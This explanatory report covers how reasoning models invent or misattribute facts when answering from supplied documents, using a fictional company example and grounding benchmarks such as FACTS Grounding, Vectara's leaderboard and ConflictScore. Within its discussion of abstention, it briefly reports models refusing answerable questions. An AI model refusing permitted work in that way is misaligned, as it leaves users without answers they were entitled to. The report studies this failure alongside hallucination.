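# How reasoning models invent facts when given long, noisy and conflicting documents, and what reduces it

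## What counts as an invented fact when the documents are supplied

When a language model is given documents to work from, a hallucination is a statement it presents as fact although the documents do not support it. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It gains much general knowledge from training, but that knowledge stops at some date and leaves out whatever was never public. People who need an answer about a contract, a patient's file or last quarter's accounts give the model the relevant documents along with the question. This makes invention rarer but does not stop it. It also allows new errors, because the model can repeat a mistake from a bad document or fail to mention that two documents disagree.

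Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model's context is all the text it has available for one answer: instructions, documents, earlier conversation, and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a working memory and lists a maximum of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other current models. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists slightly more, 1,050,000. Anthropic warns, however, that accuracy and recall fall as the context fills.

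Many document collections are too large to fit in a model's context, or too expensive to include every time. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for passages and places them in the context before the model answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts that the first such system searched a fixed index of Wikipedia. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual industrial version. Software cuts the documents into chunks and indexes them by meaning. When a question arrives, it fetches the closest chunks, a second model reorders them, and the best few go to the model that writes the answer. Each step can lose the evidence. In one of the paper's cases, the cut between two chunks removed the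 sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform. The system replied that the documents did not specify the platform, which was true of the passages the model had but not of the whole collection.

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, sometimes hidden from the user. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that a displayed chain is also generated text and may not show how the model reached its answer. A research agent is a model that searches repeatedly, reads the results and writes a cited report. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes a loop in which the model works out what it needs, calls a search tool, reads the result and revises its plan. It adds that retrieval does not guarantee grounding, because the results can be stale, irrelevant or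 incomplete. An agent on the open web can even cite a page that does not exist, which cannot happen when every source comes from a fixed collection.

### Five documents about one company

The distinctions are easier to remember with an example. Tarnbrook Instruments, a fictional company, makes laboratory scales. Someone gives a model these five documents and asks it to answer only from them.

| Document | Relevant content |
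|---|---|
| Current filing: annual report for 2025, published March 2026 | 412 employees on 31 December 2025 |
| Outdated filing: annual report for 2023, published March 2024 | 365 employees on 31 December 2023 |
| Press article, April 2026 | 640 employees at the end of 2025 (wrong) |
| Unrelated page: website of Tarnbrook Foods, a different company | A new Tarnbrook Foods plant cost €30 million |
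| Memo: internal, May 2026 | Tarnbrook Instruments will open a plant in Porto in 2027; no cost |

The user asks how many people Tarnbrook Instruments employs and how much the Porto plant will cost. The five documents conflict on the first question and don't answer the second. Suppose that the correct headcount is 412 and that the plant's real budget is €24 million, a figure that a trade magazine once printed but that appears in none of the documents.

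### Grounded and factual

A statement is grounded if the supplied documents support it and factual if it is true of the world, so it can be one without being the other. For *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built a data set in which the grounded and factual answers differ. They generated encyclopedia-like paragraphs that imply falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and then asked models where it is. "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" the factual one. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of that year, gave the grounded answer in 1% of cases, and in 28% when instructed to use only the context. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave it in 90% of cases without that instruction and 92% with it.

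For Tarnbrook Instruments the two properties combine like this:

| | Supported by the documents | Not supported by the documents |
|---|---|---|
| True | "It had 412 employees at the end of 2025." | "The Porto plant will cost €24 million." |
| False | "It had 640 employees at the end of 2025." | "The Porto plant will cost €18 million." |

Models that are better at answering from a supplied document are not always better at answering from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same models on long answers based on a supplied document and on short factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the document test and 57.1% on the memory test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%. The tests differ in difficulty, so comparing a model's score on one with its score on the other means little, but the reversal in the models'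 order is hard to explain if both tests measure the same skill.

The true statement about €24 million is a hallucination, even though a user might be glad to have it, because nobody can check it against the five documents and a model that fills gaps from memory could as easily have written €18 million. Yu and colleagues take this view of true statements from outside a designated document, but other researchers count them separately. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), a study of search by language models, removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three data sets. It labelled a correct answer given anyway a "gold leak" and counted only wrong answers as hallucinations. The comparison system refused 76.7% of the questions and hallucinated on 12.8%, so about a tenth of its responses were leaks. Counting those leaks as hallucinations would nearly double its error rate.

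The figure of 640 poses the opposite problem, since the model follows its instructions and the user still gets a false answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how strictly a model can follow such instructions. Its model was told to answer only from the context and was given three true but off-topic passages. It abstained in all 147 runs, meaning it responded that the documents did not settle the question. The same model had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no documents, though necessarily under a different instruction. Following instructions this strictly keeps the model's memorized knowledge out of the answer, including any that might have exposed a corrupted passage.

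The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted between the two properties. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarization, where it covered unsupported additions even if they were true, to its current loose use for anything factually wrong. In one example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might not.

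They would fix this by requiring every definition to name the reference that decides what is true, the part of it the model can see, and a rule for conflicts. An evaluator then splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked by themselves, and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer counts as hallucinated if and only if at least one claim is false. Requiring an explicit reference and conflict rule is sound, but counting only false claims is too lenient for document work. If the five Tarnbrook documents are the whole reference, an invented cost of €18 million would be marked unknown, because nothing in them contradicts it, and so it would not count as a hallucination. Yu and colleagues define hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference, which would include the invented cost. Their test is more useful for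 somebody who asked for an answer from the documents.

Finally, a document can support a statement even if the model didn't get the statement from that document. A model might produce 412 from memory, and the current filing would still support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a citation added to such an answer can be correct and still misrepresent where the answer came from.

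### Four ways an answer goes wrong

Even with those definitions fixed, "the model got it wrong" covers four different failures, which researchers measure separately.

One kind of hallucination is fabrication, in which a model gives a specific answer that appears nowhere in the documents, like the €18 million. Leung and colleagues found a medical case in which their system was asked for a patient's past history and gave Parkinson's disease with tremors, although the reference answer said the patient was "generally healthy" before the symptoms began. A false denial is less obvious. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system answered that the company had raised nothing, but the passages contained nothing about fundraising. "Tarnbrook has set no budget for Porto" would be the same mistake.

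Models often answer questions whose answers aren't in the supplied documents, even when told to abstain. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such questions. They also refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions that the documents did answer, so counting refusals alone would make an over-cautious model look better than it is.

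A model can also attach a real fact to the wrong entity or source. The €30 million is in the documents, but it belongs to Tarnbrook Foods. That page is a hard distractor for the cost question, meaning a passage on the same topic that does not contain the right answer. Giving the figure for Porto is a hallucination because no document supports it, but it is harder to spot than an invented number because a text search for "€30 million" would find a match. *Noēsis* (2026), a retrieval system for small models, uses the term "cross-file confusion" for data from one source that appears under another source's name. A model can also attach a fact to the wrong time. "Tarnbrook has 365 employees" takes an accurate figure from the outdated filing and presents it as current.

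Repeating a false claim from a misleading document is a different kind of error from inventing a fact, because a supplied document supports the claim. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied this error by taking questions that five frontier models could reliably answer unaided and adding a document that argued for a wrong answer. This creates a memory conflict, a disagreement between a supplied document and what the model learned in training. On most question sets, the models followed the document in the majority of cases, and only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, where the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict, from flagged adoption, where it follows the document but mentions the conflict, which gives the user a reason to check the answer.

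A remedy for fabrication may do little to stop models from repeating false claims in the documents they are given. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with the evidence either missing or replaced by a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer. When explicitly told to abstain if unsure, the models answered at most 3% of the questions with the evidence missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% with the misleading passage. Warning models about bad sources may not work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, most models repeated untrustworthy material nearly every time despite instructions to disregard it, although they did much better when asked to settle a contradiction between sources.

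The last failure is stating one side of a disagreement as settled. "Tarnbrook Instruments has 412 employees" is true and grounded, but it leaves out a source conflict, meaning two supplied documents that give incompatible answers to the same question. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the answer engine Perplexity. When asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, Perplexity retrieved documents with differing views but answered with an unqualified yes, leaving out medical exceptions such as allergies. Many existing measures accept a claim like that because they require only one supporting document. ConflictScore compares the claim with each document separately and marks it as conflicting when at least one supports it and at least one contradicts it.

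Some apparent conflicts disappear once the dates are added. The 365 and the 412 are both right because they refer to dates two years apart, but 412 and 640 refer to the same day, so they cannot both be right. When the conflict is real, averaging the figures makes the problem worse. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of divergent historical accounts, considers two sources that give 15,000 and 1,500 casualties for the same event. Averaging them for balance would produce 8,250, a fabricated figure that appears in neither source. The study also warns against false balance, since a report can describe a disagreement without treating both sides as equally credible.

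### Good and bad replies

For the Tarnbrook questions, a reasonable conflict rule is that a company's own annual report outranks a press article on its headcount. With that rule, good and bad replies look like this:

| Question | Bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many people does Tarnbrook Instruments employ? | "Tarnbrook Instruments employs 640 people." | "412 at the end of 2025, according to its annual report for that year. A press article from April 2026 gives 640 for the same date; the annual report is the better source for this figure." |
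| How much will the Porto plant cost? | "The Porto plant will cost €30 million." | "The documents give no cost. A memo from May 2026 records the plan to open the plant in 2027, without a budget." |

A vague answer would avoid every error in the table. "Tarnbrook has a sizeable workforce" is hard to fault against the documents, but it is useless to the user. Cheng and colleagues disqualify such replies in their grounding test. One example is the answer that a company "faced challenges" when the user had asked for the main reasons its revenue fell. Declining to give the headcount would also be a mistake, because the current filing is good enough evidence to answer from.

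## How an answer is checked against its documents

Checking an answer against its documents usually takes three steps: splitting the answer into atomic claims, labelling each claim against the documents, and combining the labels into a score. Suppose a model answers both Tarnbrook questions in one sentence: "Tarnbrook Instruments had 412 employees at the end of 2025 and will open a plant in Porto in 2027 at a cost of €30 million." A checker might split and label it like this:

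| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook Instruments had 412 employees at the end of 2025. | Supported | Current filing |
| Tarnbrook Instruments will open a plant in Porto. | Supported | Memo |
| The Porto plant will open in 2027. | Supported | Memo |
| The Porto plant will cost €30 million. | Not supported | The figure belongs to Tarnbrook Foods |

Three of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 75% on a measure that counts claims. Liu and colleagues built ConflictScore on an earlier measure of this kind, FActScore, which reports the share of an answer's claims that a collection of texts supports. Other measures pass or fail the whole answer, and one unsupported claim fails it. If each of a model's claims has a 99% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a 74% chance of passing. The model's hallucination rate would be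 1% by claim and 26% by answer, so rates with different units aren't comparable.

Splitting can introduce errors. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it will cost €30 million" must name the Tarnbrook Instruments plant in Porto. Otherwise, a checker might match it to Tarnbrook Foods. Without the words "at the end of 2025", the correct headcount would seem to contradict the outdated filing. Labelling whole sentences avoids this, but then the sentence above gets one label for three good claims and a bad one. Liu and colleagues considered splitting largely reliable with the best current models and looked for errors mainly in the labelling.

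### Classifiers and judges

People can do the labelling, but not for thousands of long answers, so most evaluations use a model. An entailment classifier is a small model that compares two texts and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Given the memo and the claim that the Porto plant will open in 2027, it should label the claim as following from the memo. These classifiers need little compute. Some return a single number instead of a label, so whoever runs the check has to choose a cut-off.

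A model judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to check an answer against its documents. The instructions can include detailed rules, such as that a greeting needs no evidence. But a judge costs more to run, and it can misread a long document just as the model being tested can. Liu and colleagues warn that giving a judge all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long contexts.

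Judges may evaluate answers better when given examples of hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a judge developed out of dissatisfaction with existing detectors, which uses a pool of hallucinations that human annotators have already marked. The paper reports that this substantially improves automated evaluation, and it uses FaithJudge to rank models on summarization, question answering and turning structured data into text.

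### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the document test in the FACTS Leaderboard, uses judges of this second sort. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document or set of reviews, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the supplied text. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law and are up to 32,000 tokens long (roughly 24,000 words), which is only about 3% of the largest contexts now available. Cheng and colleagues add that the people who wrote the requests avoided anything that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The test therefore measures whether a model can stay within a text, and a high score is weak evidence that the model can, for example, calculate a growth rate from an annual report.

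An answer passes only if it meets the user's request and is grounded in the documents. The first check rules out the evasive replies described earlier, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail the second. The order of the checks doesn't affect the result. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* puts the check on the request first, while Cheng and colleagues compute a grounding score and then remove answers that failed to address the request.

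Several models judge every answer, and the test averages their scores because, according to the OECD entry, a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family. Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues introduced version 2, which kept the examples but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed their instructions.

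The new judges were chosen by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. Candidates were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. An F1 score combines how often a judge is right when it gives a label with the share of real cases it finds. The two new judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each had a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100. On ungrounded answers, which the test is meant to find, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 50 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 46.

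Those scores are easier to interpret as counts. The published rates imply that the human raters found 252 of the 320 answers grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Version | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |
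| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge catches ungrounded answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate judge in the comparison, yet it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. A judge that passed every answer would be right 79% of the time, more often than either of the new judges. The new judges are better at catching ungrounded answers, but more than half of their flags are false alarms. When a judge like this checks a single answer, a flag is a reason to open the document, and a pass is only mild reassurance.

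Changing the judges also lowers the scores. On these 320 answers, the version 1 judges would have passed 86% on average and the version 2 judges 70%, while humans passed 79%. So the old scores were probably too generous and the new ones are probably too harsh, at least for answers like these. That may explain much of why the top score fell from 83.6% at the launch in December 2024 to 74.2% a year later, even though the models had improved.

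The judges' errors wouldn't affect the rankings if they were the same for every model, but nobody has shown that they are. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third of the fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues tested. They may be good at the task, but the result would be more convincing with a judge that wasn't made by Google or OpenAI.

### Current grounding scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 results with 74.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and Grok 4 scored 54.7%. Two newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from 69.6% for GPT-5. The margins of error were plus or minus two to three points, so chance would not easily explain either decline. Newer models are not always better at staying within a document, which is a reason to test for this when switching models for document work.

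Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs the test (Google DeepMind, 2025). It keeps some of the examples private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. As of March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's grounding leaderboard with a score of 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. GPT-5.2 is much older than GPT-6 Astra, so today's best models may well score higher.

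### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, runs a leaderboard with a simpler task. Each model must summarize an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the article and making no inferences. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

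A model may also say it can't summarize the text. Such refusals don't count towards its hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining the hard articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its launch chart of the best 25 models left out any that answered less than 95% of the time.

The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and after nearly two years the leading models had similar scores. The new one has more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. About half are difficult, such as one that explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine the way it starts up. Hallucination rates rose for the leading models, as Vectara had intended, and were higher for difficult articles and for longer ones. The scoring may partly explain the trend with length, because longer articles permit longer summaries, which contain more claims,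 and each summary gets only one verdict.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 were all above 10%. Several of these are reasoning models, but they differ from the leaders in many other ways, so the list alone can't show that reasoning caused the errors.

This ranking conflicts with FACTS Grounding, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the top four, perhaps because the tests reward different behaviour. A summary that repeats a few safe sentences is unlikely to fail Vectara's check, but a FACTS Grounding judge could disqualify it for not doing what the user asked. Someone choosing a model to condense news articles might reasonably give Vectara's list more weight, while someone who needs full answers to questions about a contract should prefer FACTS.

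Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and the announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both. The ranking could still be right, but the articles are private and the announcement gives no error rate for HHEM. That error rate is the most important missing number, given how often the FACTS judges disagreed with people.

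### Why pooling the documents hides a conflict

A checker that pools the five Tarnbrook documents would pass a claim of 412 employees, which the annual report supports, and also a claim of 640, which the press article supports. An answer could get full marks with either figure and never mention the other.

ConflictScore avoids this by giving each claim a separate label for each document: supported, contradicted or irrelevant. Write D+ for the number of documents that support a claim and D− for the number that contradict it. Liu and colleagues define two scores, and for both of them lower is better:

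- ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) is the mean of D− / (D+ + D−) over all claims.

Take an answer with four claims:

| Claim | D+ | D− | In conflict? | D− / (D+ + D−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| D | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |

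Two of the four claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 0.5. The ratios add up to 1.25, so CS-R is 1.25 divided by four, or 0.3125. A pooled check would give this answer a perfect score, because every claim has at least one supporting document. CS-R is highest when most of the evidence is against a claim, so claim C counts as worse than the evenly split claim B.

Neither score detects fabrication. The invented cost of €18 million for Porto adds nothing to CS-C, and the claim's ratio is zero divided by zero, which the formula leaves undefined. ConflictScore also gives all sources equal weight. One document supports "412 employees" and one contradicts it, and the same is true of "640 employees", so the right and wrong answers get the same scores. ConflictScore needs to be used with an ordinary grounding check and a separate rule about which source to trust.

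A good answer's score depends on how the software splits it into claims. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim, so careful wording improves the score. For example, "The annual report gives 412 and a press article gives 640" has partial support from both documents and no conflict if it is treated as a single claim. If the software splits it into a claim of 412 and a claim of 640, each claim conflicts with one document, and the sentence counts as two conflicts.

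### How well ConflictScore finds conflicts

To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from five existing data sets. It has 2,293 items, each a claim with a set of documents, and in 1,280 of them the documents conflict. Some conflicts are artificial, such as a passage that says Joe Biden wrote *Dreams from My Father*. Others arise because the question is ambiguous, as when documents give the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, at different dates. The rest are differences of opinion on real web pages, such as whether infinite scrolling is good design.

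With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method classified 93.5% of the items correctly. It missed about one conflict in ten and raised a false alarm in 2.3% of the items that had no conflict. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost as well.

The rate of false alarms is low partly because many items are easy. In most of the data sets, an item without a conflict pairs one supporting document with random documents about other questions, and few judges would find a contradiction among them. The opinion questions kept their original web pages, and on those Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly reported a conflict 16% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 29% of the time. These figures are rough because there are only 79 such items, but they are closer to what a user with real search results should expect.

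Liu and colleagues then inspected 50 of the roughly 150 errors by hand. In 28, the data set's label was wrong, often because an answer had gone out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradict themselves, such as an article that reports research on cats reading human emotions and then concludes there is no evidence that they can. The judge drew a wrong inference in 6 cases and confused two entities in 5. If the same proportions held for all the errors, the judge's true accuracy would be about 97%. That estimate is probably slightly high, because the audit covered only items where the judge and the label disagreed, and some wrong judgements will have matched wrong labels.

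### Scores for model-written reports

The same paper used ConflictScore to grade reports. Three models wrote three paragraphs on each of 100 contested topics, using documents that disagreed. The plain prompt didn't mention disagreement. A balanced prompt told the model to hedge and to acknowledge conflicts, and a stricter version added detailed rules, such as naming the source of each piece of information. The CS-C scores hardly moved:

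| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims in these reports were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. CS-R was much lower, between 0.14 and 0.19. Even if all of it came from these conflicted claims, only about three in ten of the relevant documents would contradict a typical conflicted claim, which suggests that the models mostly stated the majority view.

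Asking for balance may have seemed ineffective partly because of the measure used. Liu and colleagues, who call the results suggestive rather than conclusive, suspect that the stricter prompt produced more sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". A reader would call such a sentence balanced, but the splitter turns it into two conflicted claims. Human ratings of the same reports would show whether the writing improved.

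Feeding the detected conflicts back to the model had a clearer effect. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, four models chose between two answers using ten search results. They then checked their choice with ConflictScore and answered again. Accuracy was 1.0 to 4.1 points higher than on the first attempt, and 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most. Among the questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

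In one of the spoiled cases, a model had first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer on the second attempt because several search results stated that chewing is illegal too. The method is limited because detecting that documents disagree doesn't establish which of them is right. Asking a model to first assess how trustworthy the documents are improved one system's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

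This takes time because every claim has to be checked against every document. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to check the 2,293 items of ConflictBench, which have one claim each. A report with 60 claims and ten sources would need 600 checks. Liu and colleagues suggest checking only the most important claims when checking all of them is too much.

### A measurement from hospitals

Leaderboards use documents picked for a test, whereas a preprint posted by Bodanki and colleagues in August 2026 examines a tool already in use in a system of seven hospitals. The tool summarizes patients' records inside the hospitals' own record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results. The researchers collected 706 summaries and built a detector that splits each one into atomic claims and checks them. They developed the detector on 30 summaries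 and compared it with physicians' verdicts on another five. On the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the sixty claims in an average summary.

The figure depends on the detector, whose labels matched the physicians' on 96.95% of the 295 claims in those five summaries. This is encouraging, since a detector that never flagged anything would have matched on only about 88% if the true rate is near 12%. Still, the nine disagreements mean the detector could be overstating the rate by about three percentage points if all were false alarms, or understating it by as much if all were misses. Five summaries are also a small sample of a hospital's varied records. A true rate anywhere from 8% to 15% would be unsurprising.

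Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, but the measurement does not establish that. A flag could equally mean that the tool attached a real test result to the wrong date. Either error gives a doctor reason to check the record, but a developer would fix them differently.

Another clinical study found a much lower rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Of those, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The rate for the hospitals' tool was about eight times as high, but the two studies' methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences in experimental notes and relied on human readers, while the hospital study counted claims in summaries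 from real use and relied mostly on software.

The hospital tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a doctor who has checked one version can't rely on the next. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Many notes are repetitive, so a good summary needn't use them all, but checking only the claims in a summary won't reveal a missing allergy. Finding omissions requires starting from the record, as Asgari and colleagues did when they measured a separate omission rate of 3.45%.

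## How length and misleading passages draw attention from the evidence

A model can answer from the wrong passage even when the right one is in its context. Attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next word, is part of the reason. A model contains many attention heads, which each do this calculation separately. A head scores every token in the context by how well it matches the current point in the text. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

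The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in attention. A token that scores 2.2 higher than another gets nine times as much attention, and one that scores 8 higher gets about 3,000 times as much. Because total attention is fixed, every added token reduces the amount left for the others. Thousands of poorly matching tokens may take up almost none of the total, while a few close matches can take up most of it. For example, if someone asks how many people Tarnbrook Instruments employs, tokens in the 2023 annual report should score almost as high as those in the 2025 report, because the two reports use nearly the same words.

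### A formula for the lost attention

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, work out how much attention the right passage keeps as hard distractors replace weaker ones. Suppose the right passage has T tokens and the distractors have R times as many. A share p of the distractor tokens is hard and the rest is weak. Every token in the right passage scores s. Weak distractor tokens score lower by a margin Δe, and hard ones by a smaller margin Δh. Before the division, the three groups contribute:

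- right passage: T · e^s
- weak distractors: (1 − p) · R · T · e^(s − Δe)
- hard distractors: p · R · T · e^(s − Δh)

The right passage's attention is its own contribution divided by the sum of all three. Dividing top and bottom by T · e^s gives

attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb), where a = R · e^(−Δe) and b = R · e^(−Δh).

The paper's formula includes a term for the question and instructions, which this report leaves out. The paper also uses the raw number of distractor tokens for R, without dividing it by the length of the right passage. This makes the calculated attention too low, but the curve still falls fastest at the start.

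For example, if R = 1,000, Δe = 8 and Δh = 2.2, then a is about 0.34 and b is about 111. An R of 1,000 corresponds to a context of roughly 128,000 tokens made of 128-token passages.

| Hard share of distractors | Calculation | Attention on the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 / (1 + 0.34) | 75% |
| 1% | 1 / (1 + 0.33 + 1.11) | 41% |
| 10% | 1 / (1 + 0.30 + 11.08) | 8% |
| 50% | 1 / (1 + 0.17 + 55.40) | 1.8% |
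| 100% | 1 / (1 + 110.80) | 0.9% |

The first tenth of the hard distractors, about a hundred passages here, causes about 90% of the total loss of attention.

The margins in the example are close to real ones. Gao and colleagues measured them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using the 1–2% of attention heads that do most to locate relevant text. Repeated filler sentences scored about 7 to 10 below the right passage, and hard distractors only 2 to 3 below. On average, the two differed by 5.83, a gap that gives a hard distractor token about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. But these are averages of raw scores, and the exponential gives extra weight to the few tokens that score far above average, so the percentages in the table are best read as an illustration of the general pattern.

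### Accuracy falls less steeply than attention

To see whether answers suffer in the same way, Gao and colleagues mixed one right passage with distractors in random order. They tested 200 questions per setting, using four question sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts) and contexts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, minus any in which GPT-4o mini found the answer. The rest of the context was either a few simple sentences, such as "The grass is green", repeated many times, or random Wikipedia passages.

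The results for Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentences as the weak filler, were:

| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of the loss in the first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

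If every hard distractor did equal damage, each share in the last column would be 10%. (The 58% is attributed to Qwen2.5-7B in the paper's text, but the paper's tables show that it belongs to Llama-3.1-8B.) With only 200 questions per setting, these shares are rough, and the order of the models in that column means little. But all four shares are far above 10%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

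They are also well below the example's 90% figure for attention. A model can apparently still answer correctly after much of its attention has moved away from the evidence. With 1% hard distractors, or about ten passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.5 points of accuracy, although attention to the evidence falls by almost half in the example.

The damage is smaller in short contexts. At 4,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with hard distractors did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions and lowered it by 9 points on HotpotQA. At 128,000 tokens, the drops were 14.5 and 22.5 points. The formula predicts a smaller loss at 4,000 tokens if R is calculated properly, with the division. R is then only about 30, and with the same margins the right passage keeps 75% of the attention at p = 0.1. The paper's version, which omits the division, would predict a collapse at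 4,000 tokens too. The loss depends on the amount of hard-distractor text relative to the right passage, which can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

These were modest open-weight models, and the largest lost 14 points, compared with 35.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect could be much smaller in the strongest current models.

Softmax causes the problem, but lowering its temperature, the number that all the scores are divided by, did not help when Gao and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which should favour the right passage, yet at 0.9 accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to work with a temperature of 1, so changing it afterwards disrupts everything else that attention does. The possible gain was small anyway, since in the example above a temperature of 0.9 would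 raise attention at p = 0.1 only from 8% to about 10%.

### Shortening the context or cleaning it

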